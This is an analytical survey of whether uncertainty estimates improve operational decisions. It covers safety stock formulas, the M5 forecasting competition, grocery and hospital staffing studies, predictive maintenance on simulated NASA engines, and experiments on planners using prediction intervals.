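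Under an order-up-to policy, the shop calculates a target for that stock and orders whatever is missing. The usual target is

forecast demand over the nine days + z × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error over the same nine days. The second term is the safety stock. The multiplier z comes from the service level, which is the probability that the stock lasts until the next delivery. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% service level requires z = 1.645. With a forecast of 20 units a day and a σ of 18, the target is 180 + 30 = 210 units. A shop with 80 units on hand and on order would order 130.

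Some companies use "service level" to mean the fill rate, the share of demand they meet from stock. In this example, a safety stock with a 95% chance of lasting until the next delivery gives a fill rate of about 99.7%, because when the shop does run out, it is usually short by only a few units. A company that aims for a 95% fill rate therefore needs much less stock than one that aims for a 95% chance of not running out.

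σ is the hardest part to get right. A common shortcut is to estimate the error for one day, here 6 units, and multiply it by the square root of nine. This works only if the errors on different days are independent, but a forecast that is too low on Monday is often too low all week. If a quarter of the daily error variance comes from misjudging the level of demand in the same way for all nine days, σ is about 31. The safety stock of 30 then gives a service level of 83%, while the shop thinks it has 95%.

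### What a better estimate can still add

The standard formula already takes uncertainty into account. A company that uses the same safety stock for every product has a fixed margin. More often, σ is calculated from each product's own past errors, which makes the margin case-specific by product but not by week. In the earlier example with two products and costs of 18 and 2, knowing each product's spread saved 22% beyond a single margin. A company that applies the formula to each product separately already has that saving.

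A new model can still improve on the formula by accounting for differences in predictability between weeks, or for errors that are not normally distributed. Suppose a product's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 in ordinary weeks and 40 in the one week in five when it is on promotion. Each unit short costs 18 and each unit left over costs 2. The best single margin costs about 72 a week on average, while a margin that changes with the week costs 56, again 22% less. But because the shop knows when its promotions are, it could get the whole saving by setting one margin for ordinary weeks and another for promotions, without a model of uncertainty.

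The choice of service level can matter more than the estimate of σ. Many companies set it by policy, but in a single-period problem the level that minimises cost is the critical fractile, which is 67% when a unit short costs 4 and a unit left over costs 2. With a standard deviation of 10, a shop that uses 95% has an average mismatch cost of 34.2, compared with 21.8 at the best level and 23.9 with no safety stock. A study that replaced this shop's formula with a sophisticated model and the right service level would report a large saving, but the shop could get that saving by changing z. A fair test therefore has to tune z to the costs first, much as the winner of the VN2 contest tuned its buffer.

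### The M5 competition

The largest public test of forecast demand distributions was a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle from March to June 2020. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. Teams received 42,840 series of past Walmart sales, ranging from single products in single stores to the total for all stores. They had to forecast nine quantiles of sales, from 0.5% to 99.5%, for each day of a 28-day period. A parallel contest on the same data asked for point forecasts.

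The organisers based the score on the pinball loss, the penalty used in quantile regression. They divided the loss for each series by that series' average day-to-day change in sales, so that fast-selling products did not dominate, and then weighted the series by their sales in dollars. The final score was the average over twelve levels of aggregation.

De Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, report that the winner of the M5 forecasting competition scored 0.154 and the runner-up 0.159. Their own entry came sixth of 909 with 0.162. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, later calculated what very simple methods would have scored. One of them, which takes the quantiles of all past sales of a series on the same weekday, would have scored 0.428. The winning score was 64% lower.

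Most of that large margin has little to do with stocking shelves. The weekday method ignores trends and seasons, which matter most for totals across many products. Shops reorder at the level of single products in single stores, where the weekday method scored 0.310 and Kolassa judged it competitive with the top 50 entries. That level counted for only a twelfth of the final score. Five of the nine quantiles were also at or below the median, and a shop would set its stock there only if leftovers cost at least as much as shortages.

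Results were similar in the point-forecast contest, where only 7.5% of the teams beat exponential smoothing, a decades-old method that averages past sales with more weight on recent ones. The best entry was more accurate than this benchmark on only 58.5% of the series. Kolassa suspects that Walmart's sales are unusually easy to forecast with simple methods because the company keeps prices steady and runs few promotions.

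De Rezende and colleagues came first at the product-store level with a statistical model rather than machine learning. About 73% of the series at that level were intermittent, with many days of no sales. The team used the negative binomial distribution, which allows sales to vary more than the simpler Poisson distribution does. For an item that sells two units a day on average with a variance of 5, the negative binomial gives a 29% chance of a day without sales, compared with 14% under the Poisson.

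Their model simulates the future one day at a time. It draws a day's sales from the distribution, updates the estimated level of demand, and then draws the next day's sales, with multipliers for the season, the weekday and events such as the Super Bowl. The team repeated this 10,000 times for each product. A shop could add up the nine days in each simulated run and use a quantile of the 10,000 totals as its stock target, which would allow for errors that persist from day to day. Adding up daily quantiles does not generally give the quantile of the total. In the earlier example with independent errors, the daily 95% quantiles add up to about 269 units over nine days, when 210 would be enough. The competition scored only daily quantiles, so it did not test the quantile of total demand used in the ordering formula.

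Forecasters could also produce a good distribution without a model built for that purpose. *Forecasting with trees*, by Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, describes a general technique that turned the winning point forecasts into a highly competitive entry for the uncertainty contest.

### How closely accuracy tracks cost

Research on forecasting and on stock control has developed largely separately. Forecasters tend to stop at measuring error, and inventory studies often take the distribution of demand as given. In *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2018) criticise forecasting competitions for measuring only accuracy and bias, and compare methods by their effect on stock, using data from M3, a predecessor of M5. In *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019) add that the most accurate model does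 not always give the best inventory results, because forecast errors often do not translate linearly into stock-outs and surpluses.

In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) used popular methods to generate quantile forecasts for the large M5 dataset, then simulated the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales under various order-up-to policies. Accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding a unit was similar to or higher than the cost of losing a sale. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not necessarily the best, especially for intermittent products and for short lead times and review periods.

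That is awkward for forecasters, because lost sales are the bigger cost for many retailers. It also seems to conflict with the theory that knowing the spread is worth most when the costs of too much and too little stock are very unequal. A likely explanation is that a shop with expensive lost sales stocks to a high quantile of demand, and a method can be accurate overall but poor at that quantile. If so, the shop should judge methods by the pinball loss at its own service level.

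The simplest way to estimate a high quantile is to sort past errors and take the one at the required rank, as split conformal prediction does. An empirical safety stock is set this way, whereas the standard formula calculates σ and assumes a normal distribution. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* (Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues, 2021) compared several such empirical methods with established statistical approaches and advanced machine learning on the M5 data. The relatively simple empirical methods led to better inventory performance than the more sophisticated ones, although the best choice depended on the quantile and the type of product.

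A hypothetical slow-moving item illustrates the error in the normal formula. Between deliveries, the shop has a 70% chance of selling none, a 15% chance of selling one, a 10% chance of selling two and a 5% chance of selling eight. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.8.

| Cost per unit short / left over | Service level | Normal formula: stock and average cost | True quantile: stock and average cost |
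|---|---|---|---|
| 18 / 2 | 90% | 3 units, 9.50 | 2 units, 8.50 |
| 39 / 1 | 97.5% | 4 units, 11.25 | 8 units, 7.25 |

The normal formula sets stock too high at 90% and too low at 97.5%, where it costs 55% more than the best choice. With enough history, a shop could fix both problems by tuning z for this product, but one z would not work for all its products because their distributions differ. This makes empirical quantiles useful, but finding the 97.5% point by rank, with the conformal correction, takes at least 39 past errors. If each error covers a separate nine-day period, that is almost a year of sales for every product.

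### Recent tests of the decision itself

Since June 2026, researchers have published several tests that use an uncertainty estimate to make an operational decision and report the decision's cost. None includes a fixed margin that the researchers describe as tuned to the costs.

The study most relevant to stock control is by Zhao and colleagues, who tested their conformal robustness method on data from Dingdong Maicai, a Chinese online grocer. They forecast a week's demand and fixed all seven days' orders in advance, with costs for buying stock, holding it and failing to meet demand. The conformal rule chose orders that limited the worst cost over a set of plausible demand paths around the forecast. They tested it on 500 store-product combinations, drawn from about 7,000 with relatively stable demand.

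With sets meant to contain 90% of demand paths, the best version of the rule cost 7.74% less than ordering by the point forecast. It cost 20% and 27% less than two robust rules that build their sets from past demand instead of the forecast, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. The saving over the point forecast was slightly larger, at 8.96%, when the sets gave less protection, covering only 50% of demand paths.

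The test also favoured any rule that ordered extra. To imitate disturbances, Zhao and colleagues multiplied each actual demand by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4. These factors average 1.1, so demand in the test was about 10% higher than in the data behind the forecasts. Adding a flat 10% to every forecast would have corrected for this. Without a comparison against that rule, readers cannot tell how much of the 7.74% came from measuring uncertainty.

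The study compares the case-by-case scaling mentioned earlier, which relies on a second model's error estimates, with one allowance applied to every product. Scaling did not consistently lower costs or improve coverage. This is some of the most direct evidence available on case-specific uncertainty in stock control, but it comes from a single week. The researchers also selected stable products, which may have excluded many of the cases in which scaling would help.

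Hospital staffing has the same structure as the stocking problem, with nurses in place of goods. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (Yang, Feelders and Siebes, 2026) starts from a model that estimates each intensive-care patient's probability of needing drugs to raise blood pressure within 24 hours. The sum of these probabilities is the expected demand, and the sum of p × (1 − p) is its variance if patients are independent. With 30 patients at 20% each, expected demand is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.2. The paper's staffing rule adds 1.28 standard deviations to expected demand and rounds up, which gives nine nurses. The hospital has to request them two hours ahead, for eight-hour shifts.

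The researchers replayed this rule on records from a large public database of intensive-care patients and averaged the results over 30 random samples.

| Staffing target | Staffing cost | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demand only | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| With a fixed buffer | 26.9 | 14.7 |
| With a margin based on current patients' risks | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| Full method, with smoothing and adjusted risks | 23.4 | 16.6 |

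Yang and colleagues describe the full method as a favourable trade-off, which is true compared with staffing for expected demand. Compared with the fixed buffer, the risk-based margin costs 15% less but leaves 15% more shortage. Ignoring any separate cost of idle staff, the fixed buffer is better if a unit of shortage costs more than about 1.8 units of staffing cost. Yang and colleagues say that shortages in intensive care are typically much more costly than overstaffing, so a hospital could reasonably prefer the fixed buffer.

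A smaller fixed buffer would be a better comparison for the risk-based margin, but the published results include only one buffer size. A hospital that used that buffer 43% of the time and staffed for expected demand otherwise would match the risk-based margin's cost, but its shortage would be about 19.4, compared with 16.9 for the risk-based margin. A permanently smaller buffer would probably also do better than alternating in this way, since the first extra nurse usually prevents more shortage than the last, but the published results don't show whether it would reach 16.9.

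Errors in the predicted risks mattered more than the choice of margin. When Yang and colleagues reduced every predicted probability by 30%, the full method's shortage rose from 16.6 to 30.3, well above the 22.9 that resulted from using no margin. The variance formula can't detect such an error because it assumes the probabilities are correct, and lower probabilities here also shrink the margin.

*Decision-Calibrated Conformal Uncertainty for Pacing Decisions in Streaming Advertising* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) considers how fast an advertising platform should spend its clients' budgets. The platform has to deliver a promised number of advertisements without overspending or showing viewers too many. The method chooses among 12 spending policies. It measures each past forecast error by the most that error could have changed any policy's value or limits, then uses conformal prediction to set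 safety margins from these measurements. An error about an audience that no campaign wants to reach therefore has no effect. If no policy stays within all its limits after these margins are applied, the method returns a shortlist instead of a decision.

No public records of real campaigns include budgets and delivery targets, so Shekhar and Howard built simulations from two public datasets. In the simulation based on data from the advertising company Criteo, acting on the point forecast yielded a value of 394.8 and broke at least one limit in five of the 30 test periods (16.7%). The new method selected a less aggressive policy, which yielded 379.5, or 3.9% less, and broke a limit in one period (3.3%). In the other simulation, based on video recommendations, the point-forecast policy broke a limit in 40% of periods and the new method selected no policy.

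The other method compared, a conformal rule that treated all forecast errors alike, was so conservative that it approved no policy in either simulation. The comparison did not include the obvious simple alternative of holding back a fixed share of each budget, with the share tuned on past periods. With only 12 policies available, such a reserve might well have led to the same choice.

### Why gains shrink on the way to the shelf

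Simulations often let a shop order any quantity, but suppliers sell in packs. Kolassa, who works for the software company SAP, reports that improvements in retail forecasts usually have a surprisingly small effect on stock. Suppose a shop starts the week with no stock, will sell three units that week, and can order only in packs of eight. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but the shop orders one pack either way.

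Kolassa looked at 929 products of a European retailer. The shop could order only 18% of them singly, and 41% came in cartons of 12. With the simple methods Kolassa had tested on the M5 data, between 88% and 97% of the forecasts of the 97.5% quantile were 12 units or fewer. Many different forecasts would therefore lead to the same order of one carton, or to no order if the shelf already held enough. A shop that rounds up to full cartons of 12 also orders an average of 5.5 units more than it needs, if every remainder is equally likely. This margin can exceed the safety stock of a slow-moving product.

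Minimum order sizes have the same effect on a larger scale. A short list of possible actions also has this effect. In the Criteo simulation, Shekhar and Howard tried seven forecasting models with different errors, and all seven led to the same policy.

The organisers of M5 cited earlier studies to argue that small gains in accuracy considerably reduce inventory. Kolassa replies that those studies don't apply to supermarkets, because one covers a pharmaceutical company's monthly sales, another covers aircraft spare parts, which are expensive and don't come in packs, and a third uses unrealistic assumptions. Kolassa expects accuracy to matter during promotions, when orders are much larger than a pack. Demand is also less predictable then, so promotions are a good place to look for a gain from uncertainty estimates that vary by week. M5 offers little evidence on this because Walmart runs few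 promotions.

Products also share limited space. Suppose a delivery van holds 1,000 units, the forecasts add up to 960, and the safety stock formula adds another 200. Only 40 of those 200 will fit, so most of the calculated safety stock can't be delivered. Better uncertainty estimates could still help the shop divide the 40 units among its products, and might be more valuable when space is scarce. But for that the shop needs a rule that plans all the products together, and the standard formula treats each one separately.

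Finally, sales records understate demand when the shelf is empty. Suppose weekly demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a shop always starts the week with 110 units. Its recorded sales never exceed 110, and they average 96 with a standard deviation of 15. A manager who applies the 95% formula to these records would stock about 120 units, which is enough in only 85% of weeks.

A test on the same records would not reveal the problem. No recorded week exceeds 110, so the stock of 120 never runs out in the test, and any larger margin looks like waste. Researchers can estimate the missing demand, as Zhao and colleagues did with a separate model for the grocery data. The test then depends on that model's estimates for the weeks when demand exceeded supply, which are the weeks safety stock is meant to cover.

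## Simulation studies of maintenance planning

Well-maintained machines provide few failures to study, so researchers often test maintenance rules on simulated machines, which can run until they break at no cost.

### When to replace a part

Replacing a part early wastes working life, and replacing it late risks a costlier failure. The usual measure of how well a policy balances the two is its long-run cost rate:

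expected cost per part / expected time in service per part.

Suppose a planned replacement costs 10 and a failure costs 100, and time in service is counted in operating cycles, such as flights.

| Planned replacement after | Parts that fail first | Cost per 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cycles | none | 10.0 |
| 170 cycles | 1%, after 150 cycles on average | 6.4 |
| 200 cycles | 5%, after 160 cycles on average | 7.3 |

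Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, warn that some studies average the parts' separate cost rates instead of dividing total cost by total cycles, which gives a different answer. If two parts cost 10 each and last 100 and 300 cycles, the true rate is 20 per 400 cycles, or 5 per 100. The average of their separate rates is 6.7 per 100.

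When a model gives each part a distribution of remaining useful life, the team can replace a part at any check where its chance of failing before the next check exceeds a threshold p. Earlier work set p to the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a failure. If these costs are 10 and 100, p is 10%, the point at which the expected failure cost of waiting, 100 × p, equals the cost of replacing now. Kamariotis and colleagues object that this ignores later periods. Waiting only postpones the cost of 10. If checks are 10 cycles apart and parts cost about 5 per 100 cycles, postponing saves about 0.5, while a failure costs an extra 90. The break-even probability is then 0.5/90, or about 0.6%.

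This rule uses case-specific uncertainty only if some predictions are more uncertain than others. Suppose every part's predicted life follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 cycles. The chance of failure within 10 cycles reaches 0.6% when the predicted mean falls to about 40 cycles, so the team could ignore the distribution and use a tuned fixed margin, replacing every part at a predicted mean of 40. If the standard deviation were 6 cycles for some parts and 24 for others, the right limits would be 25 and 71 cycles, and a single limit for all parts would be a compromise.

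### NASA's simulated engines

C-MAPSS is a NASA program that simulates a turbofan engine, and also the name of a public dataset made with it. The dataset has four subsets, which differ in the number of flight conditions (one or six) and fault types (one or two). Each engine starts out healthy, then at some point develops a fault that grows exponentially until the engine fails. For every flight, the data include readings from 21 sensors, seven of which have constant readings.

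The records for the official test engines stop before failure, because the original task was to predict how long the engines had left. To evaluate a maintenance plan, researchers need to know when each engine would have failed, so they usually split the 709 training engines into one group for building the model and another for testing the plan.

### A distribution against a plain mean

Lee and Mitici (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics*, trained a network on one of these subsets and ran it repeatedly with Monte Carlo dropout to get a distribution of remaining life. Every 30 cycles, a planning policy either schedules a replacement within the next 30 cycles or waits. A failure costs 2, while a planned replacement costs 1 minus 0.01 for each cycle of notice, because more notice leaves more time to prepare.

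In one of Lee and Mitici's examples, engine 173 had a predicted mean remaining life of 16.87 cycles but only 14 cycles left, so it would have failed before a replacement planned for cycle 16. The predicted distribution gave a chance of over 45% that the engine would fail in fewer than 14 cycles, and the most likely cycle for failure was the 12th, at 8.0%. Lee and Mitici suggest that a planner who saw this distribution would replace the engine at cycle 12, shortly before it would have failed.

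The example is less convincing when expected costs are compared. Those figures imply a chance of at least 37% that the engine fails by cycle 12. Since a replacement then costs 0.88, the expected cost of the plan is about 1.3, compared with about 1 for replacing the engine immediately. Replacing the engine at cycle 12 avoided a failure only because the engine happened to last until cycle 14. A planner who had only the mean could also have avoided the failure by subtracting three cycles from every prediction.

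For the full comparison, Lee and Mitici trained the policy with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its choices by trial and error. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs of 3,000 cycles.

| Policy | Total cost | Replacements | Replacements after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for failure | 27.99 | 13.99 | 13.99 |
| Replace at the predicted mean | 25.23 | 14.00 | 10.87 |
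| Learned policy, using the distribution | 17.84 | 14.89 | 0.62 |
| Perfect knowledge | 16.10 | 13.95 | 0 |

The learned policy cost 29.3% less than replacing engines at their mean predicted remaining life, and Lee and Mitici say a distribution has an evident benefit over a point estimate. But the mean-based policy has no safety margin, and about 11 of its 14 engines failed. The learned policy also plans with a trained network instead of a one-line rule, so the 29.3% saving combines the effects of at least a safety margin, a better planner and the uncertainty estimates.

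A rough calculation suggests that the margin is most of it. The network's typical error on this subset was 14.5 cycles. If errors follow a normal distribution and every engine leaves service 25 cycles before its predicted failure, about 4% of engines fail and the total cost is about 19, which is more than four-fifths of the saving. This ignores the 30-cycle planning windows. It also uses a price of 1.15 per planned replacement, which the published totals imply even though the stated price never exceeds 1. (At the stated prices, the learned policy's advantage over the plain mean would be larger, at least 35%.)

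The learned policy's result is probably optimistic too, because Lee and Mitici evaluated the policy on the same 130 engines they used to train it. They trained the prediction network on a separate 130. In 5,000 policy training runs of about 14 engines, each engine would have appeared around 500 times.

Lee and Mitici argue against fixed thresholds using three engines as examples. Scheduling each replacement for when the predicted chance of failure passes 11% would have let two of them fail. A 1% threshold would have saved all three, but they object that it replaces two of the engines too early. By their own cost figures, the early replacements would have added about 0.12 to the cost of planned work and wasted about 12 cycles of engine life, while the two failures would have added about 2.3. A low threshold looks rather good on this evidence, and they did not tune one on the full set of engines.

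### Sensors against a calendar

*Dynamic predictive maintenance for multiple components using data-driven probabilistic RUL prognostics* (Mitici, de Pater and colleagues, 2023) replaced the trained policy with an explicit calculation. For each possible replacement date, the method calculates the engine's expected cost and expected life from its predicted distribution of remaining life, then chooses the date with the lowest ratio of cost to life. The best date was usually close to the lower end of the 99% interval. For one engine with a predicted mean of 113.7 cycles and an interval from 83 to 144, the method scheduled replacement 83 cycles ahead.

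They then simulated a fleet of 50 engines over ten years, 10,000 times. The hangar could take one engine a day, and each engine had a regular maintenance slot every 10 to 20 days. A planned replacement cost 10, a failure 50 and an extra slot another 10. At one point, engine 9 had a 7.7% chance of failing before its next free slot. The expected failure cost was 3.85 (misprinted as 7.7 in the paper), so the engine stayed in service. Ten days later the chance had risen to 26.5% and the expected cost to 13.25, so the schedule added an extra slot immediately.

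This approach cost 53% less than time-based maintenance. The time-based policy had about 62 failures per decade, while this approach had a total of 26 across 10,000 simulated decades. Perfect knowledge would have saved a further 14%.

The time-based policy uses only the lifetimes of 568 other engines, pooled from all four subsets. Every engine that has flown 220 cycles therefore gets the same failure probability, whatever its sensors show. Most of the 53% could come simply from using sensor data. The study doesn't include a point forecast with a tuned margin, which would use the same data.

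Mitici and colleagues list the predicted mean remaining life and the recommended replacement date for four engines at five points in their lives. A simple rule subtracts 31.5 cycles from the predicted mean and replaces the engine at once if nothing is left. In 19 of the 20 cases, this gives a date within four cycles of the one that the full calculation recommends. This is only a partial check, because the margin of 31.5 comes from the same 20 cases and they cover only four engines. But the agreement is what one would expect if the predictions are all about equally uncertain.

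A second paper by the same group suggests that they are. *Predictive Maintenance Planning Using Renewal Reward Processes and Probabilistic RUL Prognostics* (Mitici, de Pater and colleagues, 2023) gives standard deviations for four engines, which ranged only from 10.5 to 14.0 while the engines had 30 or more cycles left. Near the end of an engine's life, the full calculation amounted to a threshold on one probability. Across all 141 engines tested, it recommended immediate replacement whenever the predicted chance that the engine had no life left was at least 0.4%.

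In one case in the same paper, the uncertainty estimate gave no warning of the failure. Engine 240 had 40 cycles left, but its predicted mean was 85, with a 99% interval of 51 to 117, and the recommended replacement date fell seven cycles after the actual failure. Twenty cycles after this prediction, new sensor readings had lowered the mean to 26, and the recommendation changed to immediate replacement. Frequent updating allowed the engine to be replaced before it failed, and would have helped a point forecast in the same way.

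### One probability against the whole distribution

Kamariotis and colleagues compare policies by a metric M, which is the percentage by which a policy's cost rate exceeds the rate with perfect foresight. An M of 5% means that maintenance costs 5% more than it would if the team knew every failure date. They tested three policies:

- the threshold rule, which needs only the chance of failure before the next check;
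- the calculation that Mitici and colleagues use, which finds the date with the lowest ratio of expected cost to expected life;
- a corrected version of that calculation.

The correction is necessary because the ratio treats all future parts as copies of the current one. Suppose an engine is wearing out after only 100 cycles. With a planned replacement cost of 10, it costs at least 0.10 per cycle, and the calculation values each further cycle at that rate, although a typical new engine may cost only 0.05 per cycle. The calculation therefore keeps weak engines in service too long. It also retires strong engines too early, because it values their further cycles too low. The corrected version values further cycles at the average rate for all engines.

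The first test used a simple simulator with 2,000 components that lasted 225 cycles on average. In the noisier version, predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. With p set to the ratio of the two costs, the threshold rule did worse than the other two policies at most cost ratios. Tuning p made it the best of the three at every cost ratio, and the best p was always below that ratio. Kamariotis and colleagues tuned p on the same 2,000 components they used for the comparison, but this should matter little with only one number to tune and so many components.

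In this simulator, the logarithm of every predicted life has the same standard deviation, 0.4. A 10% chance of failure within 10 cycles therefore always corresponds to a predicted median of 16.7 cycles, and any other probability threshold corresponds to some other median. This makes the winning policy mathematically the same as using a fixed margin, that is, replacing each component when its point forecast falls below one tuned limit. The simulator also can't be used to measure the value of case-specific uncertainty estimates, because a component's predicted life fully determines how uncertain the prediction is.

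The second test used four prediction models and 100 C-MAPSS engines, 80 for training and 20 for testing, with a decision every 10 cycles. Without any tuning, the threshold rule did better than the corrected calculation for three of the models and about equally well for the fourth. When a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement, M for the best model, a recurrent neural network, was 1.62% with the threshold rule and 4.76% with the corrected calculation.

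That difference is smaller than it looks. No engine failed under either policy, and the corrected calculation only moved the replacement of 13 of the 20 engines one step earlier. The calculation also relied on crude distributions. Three of the four models, including the best one, estimate only the chance of failure within a set period. To get a whole distribution, Kamariotis and colleagues trained a second copy of each to estimate the chance of failure within 20 cycles and drew a curve through the two values. The test is therefore weak evidence against full distributions, but it does show that one well-chosen probability can be enough for this decision, much as a single quantile is enough for a stock order.

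### Too few failures to tune on

Tuning a threshold requires data on failures. When a failure cost 100 times as much as a planned replacement, the best threshold for the recurrent network on the 80 training engines was 85%. This is far higher than the costs would suggest, because the model overestimated the chance of failure and tuning corrected for it. Tuning also corrected for the lender's model, which overestimated the risk of safe applicants.

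The correction was sensitive to the choice of threshold. At a threshold of 85%, none of the 80 engines failed. At 90%, two failed, which made the average cost per engine about three and a half times as high. A team that had tuned the threshold on a slightly different set of engines might easily have chosen 90%.

More data would help, but it would have to cover many engines. When a failure costs 100 times as much as a planned replacement, a policy that lets 1% of engines fail costs nearly twice as much as one that lets none fail. Yet under the first policy, a sample of 80 engines has a 45% chance of containing no failures. Kamariotis and colleagues say that 20 engines are too few for a reliable estimate of M. A fixed margin on a point forecast has the same weakness because it also depends on how often the worst errors occur.

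Koutas and Straub avoid tuning by deriving the threshold from theory. At each check, they compare replacing the part now with waiting one more step, including the cost of continuing with later parts, much like the calculation that gave 0.6% in the earlier example. In their tests on a simulator and on C-MAPSS, these rules performed about as well as tuned ones and were less prone to overfitting when data were scarce. But without tuning, nothing corrects a biased model. If a network overestimates the chance of failure, a threshold derived from theory will retire engines early, though this costs less than letting them fail.

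The best practical argument for uncertainty estimates in maintenance may be that they help companies with few recorded failures. A company with only a dozen can't reliably tune a margin, but it can start from a reasonable probability and its known costs, although a dozen failures are also too few to check whether that probability is right. A company with thousands of recorded failures can tune the margin and hardly needs a distribution.

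### Limited slots, spare parts and inspections

In *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty*, Baranowski and Bauer (2026) scheduled maintenance for five invented machines over 12 periods. A schedule that took account of age, future use and uncertain remaining life had an expected cost of 148.81, compared with 1,132.37 for a threshold rule based on remaining life alone. However, the threshold rule used a trigger probability of 0.60, with no reported tuning, and serviced machines in period 8.6 on average, compared with period 2.0 for the other schedule. A lower trigger would have led to earlier servicing, so the nearly eightfold difference in cost is weak evidence of the extra information's value.

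Their later study is more useful because it varies the quality of the information. *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (Baranowski and Bauer, 2026) schedules maintenance for four machines, with one, two or three slots available per period. It compares a schedule that minimises expected cost with one that also gives weight to the average cost in the worst 10% of scenarios.

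With fairly accurate predictions and two or three slots, the cautious schedule lowered that worst-case average by 13.4%. With three slots, this added only 0.2 units to the expected cost and moved 57.5% of the machines to a different period. With very uncertain predictions, the two schedules were almost equally good, and with three slots they were identical. When the predictions no longer show which machine is most urgent, moving one ahead of another gains nothing. With only one slot per period, the scheduler has little room to move anything. Both schedules use the same uncertainty estimates, so the study measures the effect of caution rather than the value of the estimates. But for either to help, the predictions have to distinguish between machines and the team has to be free to act on them.

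A replacement also needs a spare part, and a rule that ignores this can be costly even when predictions are good. In another test by Kamariotis and colleagues, a spare took 20 cycles to arrive and each cycle of delay cost 10. For one engine that would have failed at cycle 200, the rule ordered the spare at cycle 170 and took the engine out of service at cycle 180, ten cycles before delivery. The delay cost 100, as much as the replacement itself. A rule that accounted for whether a spare was in stock would have helped more than better predictions.

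*Sequential Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Predictive Maintenance* (Chen and Liu, 2025) also accounts for the cost of inspections. One trained policy decides whether to replace a C-MAPSS engine, and a second decides when to inspect it next. Chen and Liu report at least 15% less unused life at replacement, with no unplanned replacements, and inspection intervals nearly 10% longer. The reduction in unused life is small in absolute terms. Lee and Mitici's policy left 12.8 cycles unused per engine, and 15% of that is about two cycles, or 1% of an engine's life. The longer intervals could be worth more if inspections are expensive.

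### From simulated engines to real ones

All these costs come from simulated equipment, and the simulations leave out much of what makes maintenance difficult. C-MAPSS engines run to failure without maintenance, so the data don't show what an overhaul would achieve. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses the dataset to choose when to overhaul engines within a budget of crew hours, and has to assume the effect of each overhaul. The replacement studies instead assume that each replacement makes the engine as good as new. Koutas and Straub also assume that replacement takes no time and that every failure is obvious when it happens.

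Kamariotis and colleagues add that real engine maintenance depends on workshop capacity, parts delivery times and the chance to combine repairs. These constraints can matter more than the exact date a model recommends. If the hangar is free only every 15 days, two forecasts that differ by five cycles will often lead to the same booking, just as different demand forecasts can lead to the same order of one carton.

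Real records also lack the outcomes needed for a test. An airline that retires an engine early never learns when it would have failed, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The engines in a C-MAPSS test are simulated by the same program as those in the training data, so the test never includes a new type of fault or a route with sandier air.

Some of these differences may cause simulations to understate the value of uncertainty estimates. C-MAPSS engines fail in one or two ways, and their predictions are about equally uncertain, so one fixed margin could closely match the full calculation. A real fleet may have old and new sensors, several causes of failure, and some parts with long histories and others with almost none. Its predictions would then vary much more in reliability, and a single margin would waste usable life on the predictable engines or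 risk failures among the others. If case-specific uncertainty estimates have a large value in maintenance, it is more likely to appear in such a fleet than in the simulated engines.

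## Experiments with people who see uncertainty estimates

In the tests so far, a rule turned the uncertainty estimate into an action. In many organisations, a planner or underwriter sees the estimate and makes the decision. The estimate then helps only if that person notices, understands and believes it, and acts on it correctly.

Suppose a planner's screen shows a demand forecast of 100 units with a 95% interval from 80 to 120. If each unit short costs 18 and each unit left over costs 2, the best order is 113. The planner may look only at the 100, mistake 80 and 120 for the lowest and highest demand possible, or distrust the interval after one bad week. Even a planner who avoids these mistakes still has to work out the best order from the interval. Ordering 120, the top of the interval, leads to an average cost of about 42 from shortages and leftovers, roughly half the cost of ordering 100.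 But if the unit costs are 4 and 2, ordering 120 instead of 100 raises the average cost from 24 to 41, so a planner who sees an interval can do worse than one who sees only the forecast.

A display of uncertainty can change how much people trust a forecast or what they decide, but neither change guarantees better decisions. If a planner starts ordering 120 every week in response to the interval, whether that is an improvement depends on the costs.

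### Planning production from an interval

In *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010) ran the experiment closest to the decisions in this field. Participants set production levels to meet the following week's demand for a series of products, using a point forecast, a 50% prediction interval or a 95% prediction interval. Producing too little cost either twice or half as much per unit as producing too much.

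The intervals did not improve the decisions. They also made participants less likely to respond appropriately to the difference in costs.

Converting a prediction interval into a production level is hard because the right point within the interval depends on the interval's coverage. If demand is normally distributed and shortages cost twice as much as surpluses, the best production level is 0.43 standard deviations above the forecast. This is 64% of the way from the forecast to the top of a 50% interval, but only 22% of the way to the top of a 95% interval. Goodwin and colleagues suggested a rule of thumb for using intervals and found that applying it to 85% intervals would have led to nearly optimal decisions.

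A cost ratio of two to one also leaves little room for improvement. In the earlier stocking example with this ratio, the best order saved only about 9%, so finding no improvement is weak evidence that people can't use intervals. The weaker response to costs is harder to dismiss because it is a change in the wrong direction. One possible reason for it is that a symmetric interval draws attention to its middle.

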